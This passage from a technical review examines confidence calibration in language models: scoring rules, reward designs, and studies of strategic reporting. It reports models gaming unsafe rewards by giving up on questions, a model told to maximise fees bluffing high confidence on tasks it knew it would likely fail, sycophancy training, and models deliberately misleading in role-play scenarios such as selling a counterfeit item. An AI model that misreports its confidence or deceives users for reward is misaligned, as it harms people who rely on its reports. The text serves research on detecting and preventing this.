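because the remaining terms cancel when honest reporting is optimal. The difference between $f$ and $g$ is smallest at confidence 0, so it's enough to check that a right answer with confidence 0 earns at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier weight of $k$, the right answer earns $1-k$ and the wrong one earns 0. The reward is therefore safe if $k$ is at most 1. Damani and colleagues had already proved that $k = 1$ works.

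The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes a right answer given with confidence $c$ by $-\ln c$. This penalty grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, so a fixed reward for correctness can't offset it at every confidence. If the logarithmic penalty has a weight of 1, giving up earns more reward on average than trying whenever the chance of success is below about 0.65. A designer can avoid the problem by using a small weight and setting a floor on the confidence that the model may report. With a floor of 1/202, a weight of $1/\ln 202 \approx 0.19$ is small enough.

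The usual reward for correctness alone satisfies a weaker form of the conditions, in which rewards may stay constant and honest reporting only has to tie for best. It gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but also no reason to report its confidence honestly.

### Which models gave up

Tan and colleagues tested whether models actually exploit unsafe rewards. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B after training with four rewards, the last three of which combine correctness with a confidence penalty:

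| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
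| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, training with a Brier penalty of weight 2 made the model lose about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since giving up increases the reward only where the chance of success is low. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model gave up almost completely.

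Some of the answers from the end of training show how it did this. On one question, all eight sampled answers named the same company, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. On another, all eight were phrases such as "Unknown" or "Not provided", with a confidence of 0. (Tan and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common the behaviour was.)

The theory is worse at predicting when models won't give up. Qwen2.5-3B could solve only about 32% of the hard BigMath problems, yet doubling the Brier weight barely changed its accuracy. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed no sign of giving up on DeepMath. Gemma 4 E2B, trained on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, was slightly more accurate with the logarithmic reward than with correctness alone, even though the logarithmic reward creates the stronger incentive to give up.

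Tan and colleagues leave the reason open. Part of the reason may be that average accuracy is a poor measure of the incentive. An average of 32% could come mostly from problems that the model nearly always solves and problems that it almost never solves. A deliberate error gains little on either kind, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. Another possibility is that some models rarely gave wrong answers with very low confidence during training, so training had little to reinforce.

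A safe reward can also give a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. Under the Brier reward with weight 1, attempting a question with a 5% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.0025. Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27% of the hard HotpotQA questions before training and 25% after training with this reward. It declined 6% after training for correctness alone and 53% after training with the Brier weight doubled.

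A reward can also meet all three conditions and still lower accuracy. One such reward in the experiments, which penalises overconfidence very heavily, cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. Tan and colleagues suggest that such heavy penalties slow learning because they favour low-confidence responses early on, which are less often right and so give the model fewer right answers to learn from.

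The choice among safe rewards also affects calibration. Some penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In the experiments, the trained models generally erred in the direction that their reward penalized less.

### The quiz penalty

A simpler approach is to let the model abstain and to charge for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling the model the rules of the quiz in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score of an answer that is right with probability $p$ is

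$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model that estimates $p$ accurately should answer when $p$ is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. The steel factory's threshold of 0.90 corresponds to the penalty of 9.

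Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once without mentioning a scoring rule and again with the rule in the prompt, phrased as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining every time. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

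The same experiment shows how a scoring rule can discourage a useful safeguard. The safeguard had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. With a stated penalty of zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, the score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.73. Results for the other three models changed in the same directions. A developer who selects models by accuracy on ordinary prompts would therefore reject the safeguard. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, and of the ten that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

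The quiz doesn't ask for a confidence score, but adding up many quizzes produces a reward for one. Suppose that reporting a confidence of $c$ means answering in every quiz with a threshold below $c$ and abstaining in the rest. If quizzes with threshold $t$ have weight $w(t)$, the total rewards are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Choosing $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, which is the Brier reward with weight 1. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets the weaker form of their conditions is a sum of this kind, plus a constant for each outcome.

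The sum also shows why a model has nothing to gain by giving up under the Brier reward with weight 1. A model that reports 0 abstains in every quiz and scores zero, while an honest model answers only in the quizzes where it expects a positive score.

### What calibration rewards have achieved

Damani and colleagues used the Brier reward with weight 1 in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer, then an analysis of its own uncertainty, then a confidence score. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). Its scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50. On mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26, again at similar accuracy.

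Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR was much less successful on questions unlike those in training. On the six other question sets, the HotpotQA model had an average ECE of 0.21. That is less than half the 0.46 from training on correctness alone, but still too high for a decision threshold tuned on the training questions to be reliable elsewhere.

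A checker can detect some of the remaining overconfidence without labelled answers. If a model gives several mutually exclusive answers to the same question, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 1, though by less than the totals of the model trained on correctness alone. The test could be used on any model that can be asked the same question repeatedly, but it would miss overconfidence in a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

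### Confidence values that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even the wrong answers mostly had high scores, so training would have few low scores to reinforce.

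Wang and colleagues show how much this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model reports the confidence value $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for reporting it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The training signal for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of samples and 0.30 in the other 1%. The expected Brier reward is −0.6325 for reporting 0.95 and −0.21 for reporting 0.30, so the lower score is better. Its expected reward is about 0.418 above the average across samples, but the model rarely reports it, so the training signal in its favour is only 0.01 × 0.418, or about 0.004. If the model reported each value half the time, the signal would be about 0.106, which is 25 times as strong.

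The effect was still visible after RLCR training. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not rise during training, and conclude that the model hadn't learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion seems too strong, because in their final results on mathematics, AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR and 0.72 for the untrained model.

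To fix this, they teach the model to use a wider range of scores before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the share of responses that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% were right, a right response gets a target of 0.80 and a wrong one gets 0.30, so the average target is still 0.60. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, without training it to imitate the reasoning in wrong responses.

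Starting RLCR from this fine-tuned model reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. ECE also fell for the four other training methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and average accuracy rose slightly. An ECE of 0.182 is still a large error for a system that acts on a fixed cut-off.

A model can also get stuck on a score that is too low. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence stayed near 0.10 for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy improved. Its written reasoning expressed certainty about the answer, so it was probably using the 0 to 100 scale as if it were 0 to 10. One of these runs used the safe Brier reward. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs from the same starting model. A company that trained only once might have ended up with a model that sent almost every answer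 to human review.

### Training on approval

Developers also train models on human preferences, rewarding answers that people like. GPT-4 showed the loss of calibration already described. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, its token probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning.

Initial training encourages calibration because it rewards the model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If the model gives some group of texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would increase its reward, so training tends to remove such errors. A reward for approval or correctness does not have this effect.

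The damage to token probabilities doesn't always carry over to stated confidence. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human preferences.

An extreme form of approval-seeking is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to do this also harms calibration. The reward gave Qwen3-8B 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and took away 1 point for contradicting it. Hedging earned 0.2, and confident wording earned up to 0.5 extra. Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions:

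| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained for sycophancy | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

Despite the paper's title, these figures don't show a collapse. The increase of 0.006 over the original model (p = 0.38) and the smaller difference from the model fine-tuned on correct answers (p = 0.41) could easily be due to chance. Sahoo acknowledges that neither is statistically significant.

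Sahoo also argues that sycophancy training leaves some damage that recalibration can't remove. After recalibration, ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the model fine-tuned on correct answers. But it was 0.060 for the original model, which had no sycophancy training, so the 0.005 gap between the other two is weak evidence of lasting harm.

The experiment may have been too mild to show an effect. Training lasted only 750 steps, and even before training the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled responses. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters, but part of the reward was for confident wording. The training could therefore have inflated the model's stated confidence without changing any of the measured scores.

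## An agent that is paid when its user delegates

The models in the last section were rewarded for correctness, calibration or approval, but an agent can instead be rewarded each time a user relies on it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) works out what confidence such an agent would report, then puts a language model in the same position. In the paper's example, a software engineer asks a coding agent how confident it is about each feature request, then either delegates the request or writes the code herself.

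### Players, payoffs and order of moves

The user can do a task herself, which costs her effort $e$ and always succeeds, or she can pay the agent a fee $c$ to attempt it. A completed task is worth $r$ to her. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, and it earns nothing if she does the task herself. Each of the two rounds runs as follows:

1. The agent learns its true chance of success, which is high on an easy task and low on a hard one.
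2. It reports either the high or the low value to the user.
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she didn't, she learns nothing about how it would have done.
5. She updates her opinion of the agent.

The user is unsure whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Separately, she is unsure how able the agent is. A more able agent draws easy tasks more often.

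If the user thinks the agent will succeed with probability $p$, delegating is worth $rp - c$ to her and doing the task herself is worth $r - e$. She should delegate when

$$rp - c > r - e, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{e-c}{r}$$

With a task value of 10, an effort of 6 and a fee of 2, the decision threshold is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. In the paper's experiments, the agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. At those rates, delegating an easy task is worth 8.5 − 2 = 6.5 to the user, compared with 4 for doing it herself, so she gains 2.5. Delegating a hard task is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so she loses 4.5.

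### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the final round, a strategic agent no longer has a reason to protect its reputation. If the user delegates only when the agent reports high confidence, the agent reports high confidence on every task and collects the fee.

She may still be right to delegate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half of all agents are honest. Out of 100 tasks, agents then report high confidence on the 50 easy ones and on 25 hard ones where strategic agents are bluffing. About 62% of these 75 tasks succeed, just above her threshold. If only 40% of agents are honest, the success rate falls to 59% and she stops delegating altogether, so the honest agents lose their work too.

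The first round is less obvious, because a failed bluff could cost the agent the next fee. Suppose everyone reported honestly. High reports would then come only from easy tasks, and 15% of those fail anyway, so the user would blame a failure on bad luck and still believe as strongly as before that the agent is honest. An agent with a hard task could therefore report high, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed. Reporting low would cost it the fee and make it look less able, since able agents draw fewer hard tasks. So honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium in either round (an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own).

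Once the user expects bluffing, a failure does count against the agent. If she starts with even odds on honesty and on ability, and every strategic agent reports high, one failure lowers her belief in the agent's honesty from 50% to 13%, and she stops delegating. If she starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest, a failure lowers this only to 57% and she delegates again, so an agent with that much trust can bluff every time.

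For an agent whose reputation wouldn't survive a failure, the choice depends on how much it cares about the next round. Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on the current fee and $1-\delta$ the weight on the next one. A bluff on a hard task earns $\delta c$ now and has an 85% chance of losing $(1-\delta)c$ later, so bluffing every time pays when

$$\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta), \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > 0.46$$

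More patient agents bluff on some hard tasks but not all. They can't stop entirely, because the user would then start forgiving failures again and bluffing would go unpunished. How often they bluff depends on the user's starting beliefs, not on $\delta$. If the user starts with even odds on both honesty and ability, the predicted rate is about 65%.

### When under-reporting pays

An agent that is rejected has no failure recorded against it, so it may have a reason to report too little confidence. Suppose a patient agent with $\delta = 0.05$ faces an easy task, where one failure would end the user's trust and a low report would keep it for certain. A high report earns 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.86 of a fee on average, while a low report earns 0.95, so the agent does better by hiding that it would probably succeed.

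This doesn't last once other agents do the same. Agents with hard tasks have far more to gain from a low report, because a bluff would earn them only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.19 of a fee. As more of them report low, a low report becomes weaker evidence of honesty and the user trusts it less. This continues until a low report is also worth only 0.19 of a fee, when an agent with an easy task clearly prefers to report high.

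Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting survives in equilibrium only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents make this interpretation hard to sustain because they report high on every easy task. If 30% of agents are honest, strategic agents would have to report high on hard tasks at least 43 percentage points more often than on easy ones. If half or more are honest, no such equilibrium exists. These equilibria are possible in theory, but real users seem unlikely to settle into one.

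The missing outcomes matter more than the equilibrium analysis implies, because real agents and users may never reach equilibrium. If a company judges an agent by its failures on delegated tasks, the agent can improve its record by declining doubtful tasks. A check against labelled answers won't reveal this, because the company has no outcomes for the tasks it took back.

### A model that knew its chances

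Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model its true chance of success to separate strategy from poor self-knowledge. The prompt also described the game, the payoffs and the user's current beliefs, and told the model that it was a strategic, high-ability agent and should maximise its total payoff. They covered 25 combinations of user beliefs and four values of $\delta$, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks for each.

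The model reported a success chance of 85% on 56% of the tasks where it knew the chance was 15%. It almost never under-reported, giving the low value on only 1.7% of easy tasks. The table compares its rate of bluffing on hard tasks with the theory:

| User's trust | Source | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive a failure | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
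| | Theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Would not survive a failure | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Theory (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

In both groups the rate stayed roughly flat and then rose between $\delta = 0.45$ and $\delta = 0.65$, where the theory predicts a jump for an agent whose reputation is at risk. The match in the lower half is weaker than it appears, because the theoretical rates for individual combinations of beliefs range from 14% to 93% and the model's rates barely varied with them.

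The model bluffed less than the theory predicts when its reputation was safe, apparently because it predicted the user's behaviour poorly. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average. When the next fee was guaranteed, it estimated that it would receive only 44% of it. When its own estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time, so a model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately would probably have bluffed more.

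### Real questions and a cut-off at 0.90

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions and asked each one twice, once plainly and once inside the game, for 1,088 pairs of answers:

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
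| Mean confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share of reports at 0.90 or above | 69% | 73% |
| Mean confidence of those reports | 0.983 | 0.978 |
| Accuracy of those reports | 86.8% | 74.0% |

A system that accepts every answer with a score of 0.90 or above would accept 690 out of 1,000 answers in the plain condition, and about 91 of those would be wrong. In the game it would accept 730, and about 190 would be wrong. The number of wrong answers accepted roughly doubles, although the total accepted rises by only about 6%.

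A baseline check would miss this, because mean confidence rose by only 0.036 overall and fell slightly among the accepted answers. A labelled-answer check with a flag threshold of 0.10 would do better, passing the plain gap of 0.096 and flagging the gap of 0.192. The plain gap would pass partly by luck, because its 95% interval spans the threshold, from 0.059 to 0.135. If the check covered only accepted answers, the gaps would be 0.115 and 0.238, and it would flag both.

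Raising the cut-off doesn't help much either, because 56% of all reports in the game were exactly 1.0, and no cut-off can divide that group. The model also used the scale much more coarsely in the game, where 94% of its reports were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% when it was asked plainly.

The doubled gap overstates how much the model exaggerated. Only about 0.035 of the 0.096 increase came from higher confidence. The remaining 0.061 came from lower accuracy, and nobody knows why it fell. Arghal and colleagues tried a shorter game prompt, a longer answer limit and a version without the instruction to reason, and accuracy fell by about 0.06 each time. Some of the extra errors above 0.90 may therefore have occurred because the model answered less accurately, rather than because it misreported its confidence.

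The evidence of exaggeration is clearer on questions where the model's confidence was low. When it reported less than 0.6 on the plain question, it reported 0.6 or more in the game 65% of the time. Some of those scores would have risen even if the model had answered the plain question again, because a low first score is partly chance. But chance doesn't explain why the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers halved.

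### Why recalibration can't restore the lost information

Bluffing gives easy and hard tasks the same score. Recalibration can correct the scale of the scores but, as the first section explained, it can't separate cases that share a score.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and every agent follows the rule measured in the first experiment, reporting a 0.85 chance of success on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56.0% of hard ones, and 0.15 on the rest. Tasks scored 0.85 succeed only 59.6% of the time, and tasks scored 0.15 succeed 17.6% of the time. Recalibration would replace the two scores with 0.596 and 0.176, which are perfectly calibrated. But both are below the user's threshold of 0.6, so she does every task herself and gains nothing. Honest reports would have gained her 2.5 on each easy task.

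Arghal and colleagues measure this loss by comparing a naive user, who takes every report at face value, with a sophisticated user, who knows how the agent reports and responds optimally. Averaged over all starting beliefs, with a matching mix of honest and strategic agents, the naive user loses 68% of what she would have gained from honest agents. The sophisticated user loses 71% of that amount, so even the best response leaves about 48% of the possible gain unrecovered. Knowing how the agent reports could recover about 20% of the possible gain.

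The share of the loss that the user cannot recover grows with her trust, from 59% when she thinks 10% of agents are honest to 95% when she thinks 90% are. If most agents are honest, following a high report is usually still her best choice, so knowing about the bluffs rarely changes what she does.

More capable agents do less damage because they have fewer hard tasks to bluff about. If every agent is strategic and none is capable, the naive user loses 562% of the possible gain, which leaves her far worse off than if she had never used an agent. She breaks even when about 64% of the agents are capable, and she still loses 36% of the possible gain to bluffing when all of them are.

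These figures depend heavily on the second round, which the experiments didn't measure. Arghal and colleagues assume that every strategic agent reports high on every task in that round, as the theory predicts. That round accounts for 66% of the naive user's loss. In the measured round alone, she loses roughly 46% of that round's possible gain.

### What the prompt and the model contribute

The experiment shows that incentives affect the reports. Bluffing increased by 12 to 16 percentage points when the weight on the current fee rose past the predicted threshold, and nothing else in the prompt changed. The headline rate of 56% doesn't measure how often a model exaggerates on its own initiative, because the prompt called the model strategic and told it to maximise its fees.

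This kind of comparison can also help reveal a model's motive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence that training produces incidentally from confidence that a model feigns to advance a goal. One way to tell them apart is to change the incentive and see whether the output changes. The mathematics experiment is weaker evidence of motive because its two prompts differ in length and wording as well as incentive, and the model was already overconfident without any mention of a fee.

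The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. Arghal and colleagues report bluffing rates for five prompts. The lowest, 56%, came from a prompt that made the model write out its expected payoffs before choosing a report. The rate was 86% with a prompt that explained the game but not how the user decides. Across the prompts, the naive user's loss ranged from 68% to 85% of the possible gain. A provider could raise or lower the bluffing rate through instructions that the user never sees.

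These results all come from one model, which is now more than a year old. A newer model might predict the user better and bluff more, or its training might make it refuse to misreport even when told to. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

### Reputation over more than two rounds

With two rounds, the user sees at most one outcome before her last decision. She would learn much more from a longer record. An honest agent fails on 15% of its high reports, while an agent following the measured rule on an even mix of tasks fails on about 40%. After 20 delegated tasks, the honest agent has a 7% chance of six or more failures, and the strategic one has about an 88% chance.

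Arghal and colleagues argue that their second round can represent everything that comes later. That is reasonable for the agent's choice, but it doesn't capture a user who waits for 20 results before judging. Reputation also deters bluffing only if the agent's future income depends on its record. A provider with thousands of customers who never share their experiences could lose each one after a few failures and still profit from bluffing.

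### Raising the cut-off

If exaggeration costs the agent something, the user may be able to allow for it with a higher cut-off. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that values approval at $\gamma$ but also pays a Brier penalty with weight $\beta$ for inaccurate reports. Claiming $s$ when the true chance is $p$ costs it $\beta(s-p)^2$ on average. If the user wants to approve only agents whose true chance is above $p_{\min}$, she should set the cut-off at

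$$p_{\min} + \sqrt{\gamma/\beta}$$

With $p_{\min} = 0.6$ and $\gamma/\beta = 0.09$, the cut-off is 0.90. For an agent with a true chance of 0.6, the penalty for falsely reporting 0.90 exactly equals the benefit of approval. The penalty exceeds the benefit below 0.6 and is smaller above it, so the user approves exactly the agents she wants, even though many of their scores are inflated.

A flag threshold would flag this system even though it works well. If the agents' true chances of being right are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, they all report 0.90 but are right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The inflation doesn't harm the user who set the cut-off, but it would mislead anyone else who read the score, such as a doctor using it to decide which patient to see first.

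The method fails if approval is worth too much to the agent. An agent at 0.6 can lie at most by claiming 1.0, which incurs a penalty of $0.16\beta$. If $\gamma/\beta$ is above 0.16, some agents below 0.6 will clear any fixed cut-off. The user can still screen them out by approving reports of 1.0 only some of the time, which makes lying less valuable. In the Confidence Game, the agent faces no direct penalty for inaccuracy, so no cut-off deters it in the final round.

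### Paying for results and auditing rejected tasks

Paying the agent only when it succeeds would weaken the motive to bluff but not remove it. A bluff on a hard task would still earn 15% of the fee on average, which is more than the agent would earn if the user didn't delegate. For delegation to benefit the agent only when its chance of success is above 0.6, it must lose 1.5 times as much for a failure as it earns for a success. This is the quiz penalty from the last section, $t/(1-t)$ with $t = 0.6$.

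For example, the agent could earn 3.2 for a success and lose 4.8 for a failure. It would then earn 2 on average from an easy task, the same as the old fee, and lose 3.6 on average from a hard one. The 4.8 shouldn't go to the user, because that refund would make a delegated hard task worth 5.1 to her instead of the 4 she gets by doing it herself, so she would want to delegate the tasks the agent can't do.

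Another approach is to cancel out the agent's interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. If the mayor knows what the hall booking is worth to the forecaster, she can add a payment that offsets it, so that an honest forecast pays best. If she knows it only roughly, she can limit the misreporting but not rule it out. For a language model, the value of being used comes from its training, and the user is unlikely to know that value even roughly.

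A user can penalize a bad forecast only after seeing the outcome, and a user who always follows the report never sees how rejected tasks would have gone. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring rules fail in this situation because the report determines which outcomes anyone sees. Earlier work it cites shows that for scoring rules to work, the user must take every available action with some probability. In the Confidence Game, that means delegating a few randomly chosen low-confidence tasks.

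Such audits would make it riskier for the agent to report falsely low confidence, and they would supply the missing outcome labels for low reports. They add little protection against bluffing, since the user already sees the outcome of every task she delegates. They are also expensive. Each hard task she delegates costs her 4.5 in the example above, so auditing 5% of low reports costs about 0.23 per low report. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes scoring rules that keep the incentives right by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. The score for an audited task that had a 5% chance of being audited would therefore be multiplied by 20, and a single unlucky failure could wipe out many fees.

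Audits are easier when the agent answers before the user decides, as it did with the mathematics questions. She can then check a sample of the answers she rejected without relying on any of them.

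## Low reported belief as a sign of a knowingly false answer

The agent in the last section had a reason to exaggerate because it earned a fee whenever the user delegated. A model's own estimate may be more informative when nothing depends on it. If a model writes an answer that it can recognise as false, it may give a low number when asked how likely that answer is to be true.

*Confidently Deceptive* has the strongest evidence for using self-reports this way. The researchers gave three open models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) tasks that often led them to mislead someone, and asked for two ratings of each answer.

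### Belief and commitment

The first rating, belief, is the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is factually correct, so it is a form of stated confidence. The second, commitment, is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. Commitment isn't a confidence score in the usual sense, because a debater can be sure of defending a claim well without thinking it true.

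For each rating the model picked one of ten categories, such as "almost certainly incorrect" or "strong defense". Each category counts as the middle of a tenth of the scale, so the lowest is 0.05 and the highest 0.95. The gap between commitment $c$ and belief $b$ is

$$\Gamma = c - b$$

In one scenario, Qwen played a salesperson who had to convince customers that a counterfeit luxury item was authentic. It suggested describing the item's luxurious look without naming a brand. It rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05, a gap of 0.70.

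The researchers varied the instructions in five ways:

| Prompt | Answer requested | Delivery requested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | whatever the model's reasoning leads to | none |
| Persuasive | correct | confident and persuasive |
| Plain falsehood | incorrect | plain |
| Credible falsehood | incorrect | honest-seeming |
| Inflated falsehood | incorrect | honest-seeming, with maximum certainty |

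They used these prompts on three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime provided 100 choices between an ethical and an unethical option. DeceptionBench provided 300 scenarios, like the counterfeit sale, in which a role or outside pressure gives the model a reason to mislead. MASK provided 334 items that test whether a model will contradict known facts or write disinformation.

Another model, GPT-5 Nano, then labelled each answer as deceptive or not. It was given the question, a reference answer, the answering model's reasoning and the final answer, with both ratings removed. It was supposed to flag an answer only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead, so an ordinary mistake didn't count. Its labels mostly matched those of human annotators, but they matched Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels on only 69.5% of a sample of 600 answers.

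With the neutral prompt, GPT-5 Nano flagged 57% of GLM's answers on DeceptionBench, 47% of Qwen's and 11% of GPT-OSS's. The paper calls this emergent deception because the prompt didn't request a falsehood. But "emergent" is an overstatement, since some scenarios, including the counterfeit sale, more or less require one.

These are the average ratings with the neutral prompt:

| Model and benchmark | Belief, deceptive answers | Belief, other answers | Commitment, deceptive answers | Commitment, other answers |
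|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.348 | 0.808 | 0.559 | 0.736 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.255 | 0.714 | 0.462 | 0.631 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.582 | 0.803 | 0.610 | 0.633 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.260 | 0.748 | 0.568 | 0.638 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.780 | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.589 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 0.667 | 0.804 | 0.629 | 0.637 |

For Qwen and GLM, belief was much lower in deceptive answers, while commitment fell less. On DeceptionBench, GPT-OSS's belief was instead slightly higher in deceptive answers, though there were only 27 of them. When a prompt did request a falsehood, average belief in deceptive answers was below 0.12 for every model on every benchmark.

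### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A model told to answer incorrectly might rate its answer "almost certainly incorrect" only because of that instruction. To test this, the researchers showed each model its own answer in a new conversation that contained the original question but not the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier ratings.

Reported belief mostly stayed low. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS reported an average belief of 0.05 in the falsehoods they were asked to give, the same as before. On the other two benchmarks, the averages for requested falsehoods ranged from 0.07 to 0.27. For emergent deception by Qwen and GLM, the averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for answers that GPT-5 Nano hadn't flagged.

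But the instruction did have some effect. Some of Qwen's answers to the falsehood prompts weren't deceptive, for example because it refused or openly labelled the answer as wrong. Average belief in these answers ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 in the original conversation and from 0.47 to 0.94 in the new one. A company that wants to use belief as a warning should therefore probably ask for it in a new conversation. Doing so also helped with GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, where belief in the deceptive answers fell from 0.78 to 0.56 and belief in the others hardly changed.

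### How well low belief detects deception

AUROC here is the chance that a random deceptive answer has a lower rating than a random answer that isn't deceptive. The first two columns of results cover only the neutral and persuasive prompts, and the last covers all five:

| Model and benchmark | Belief, no falsehood requested | Commitment, no falsehood requested | Belief, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
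| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 | 0.905 |
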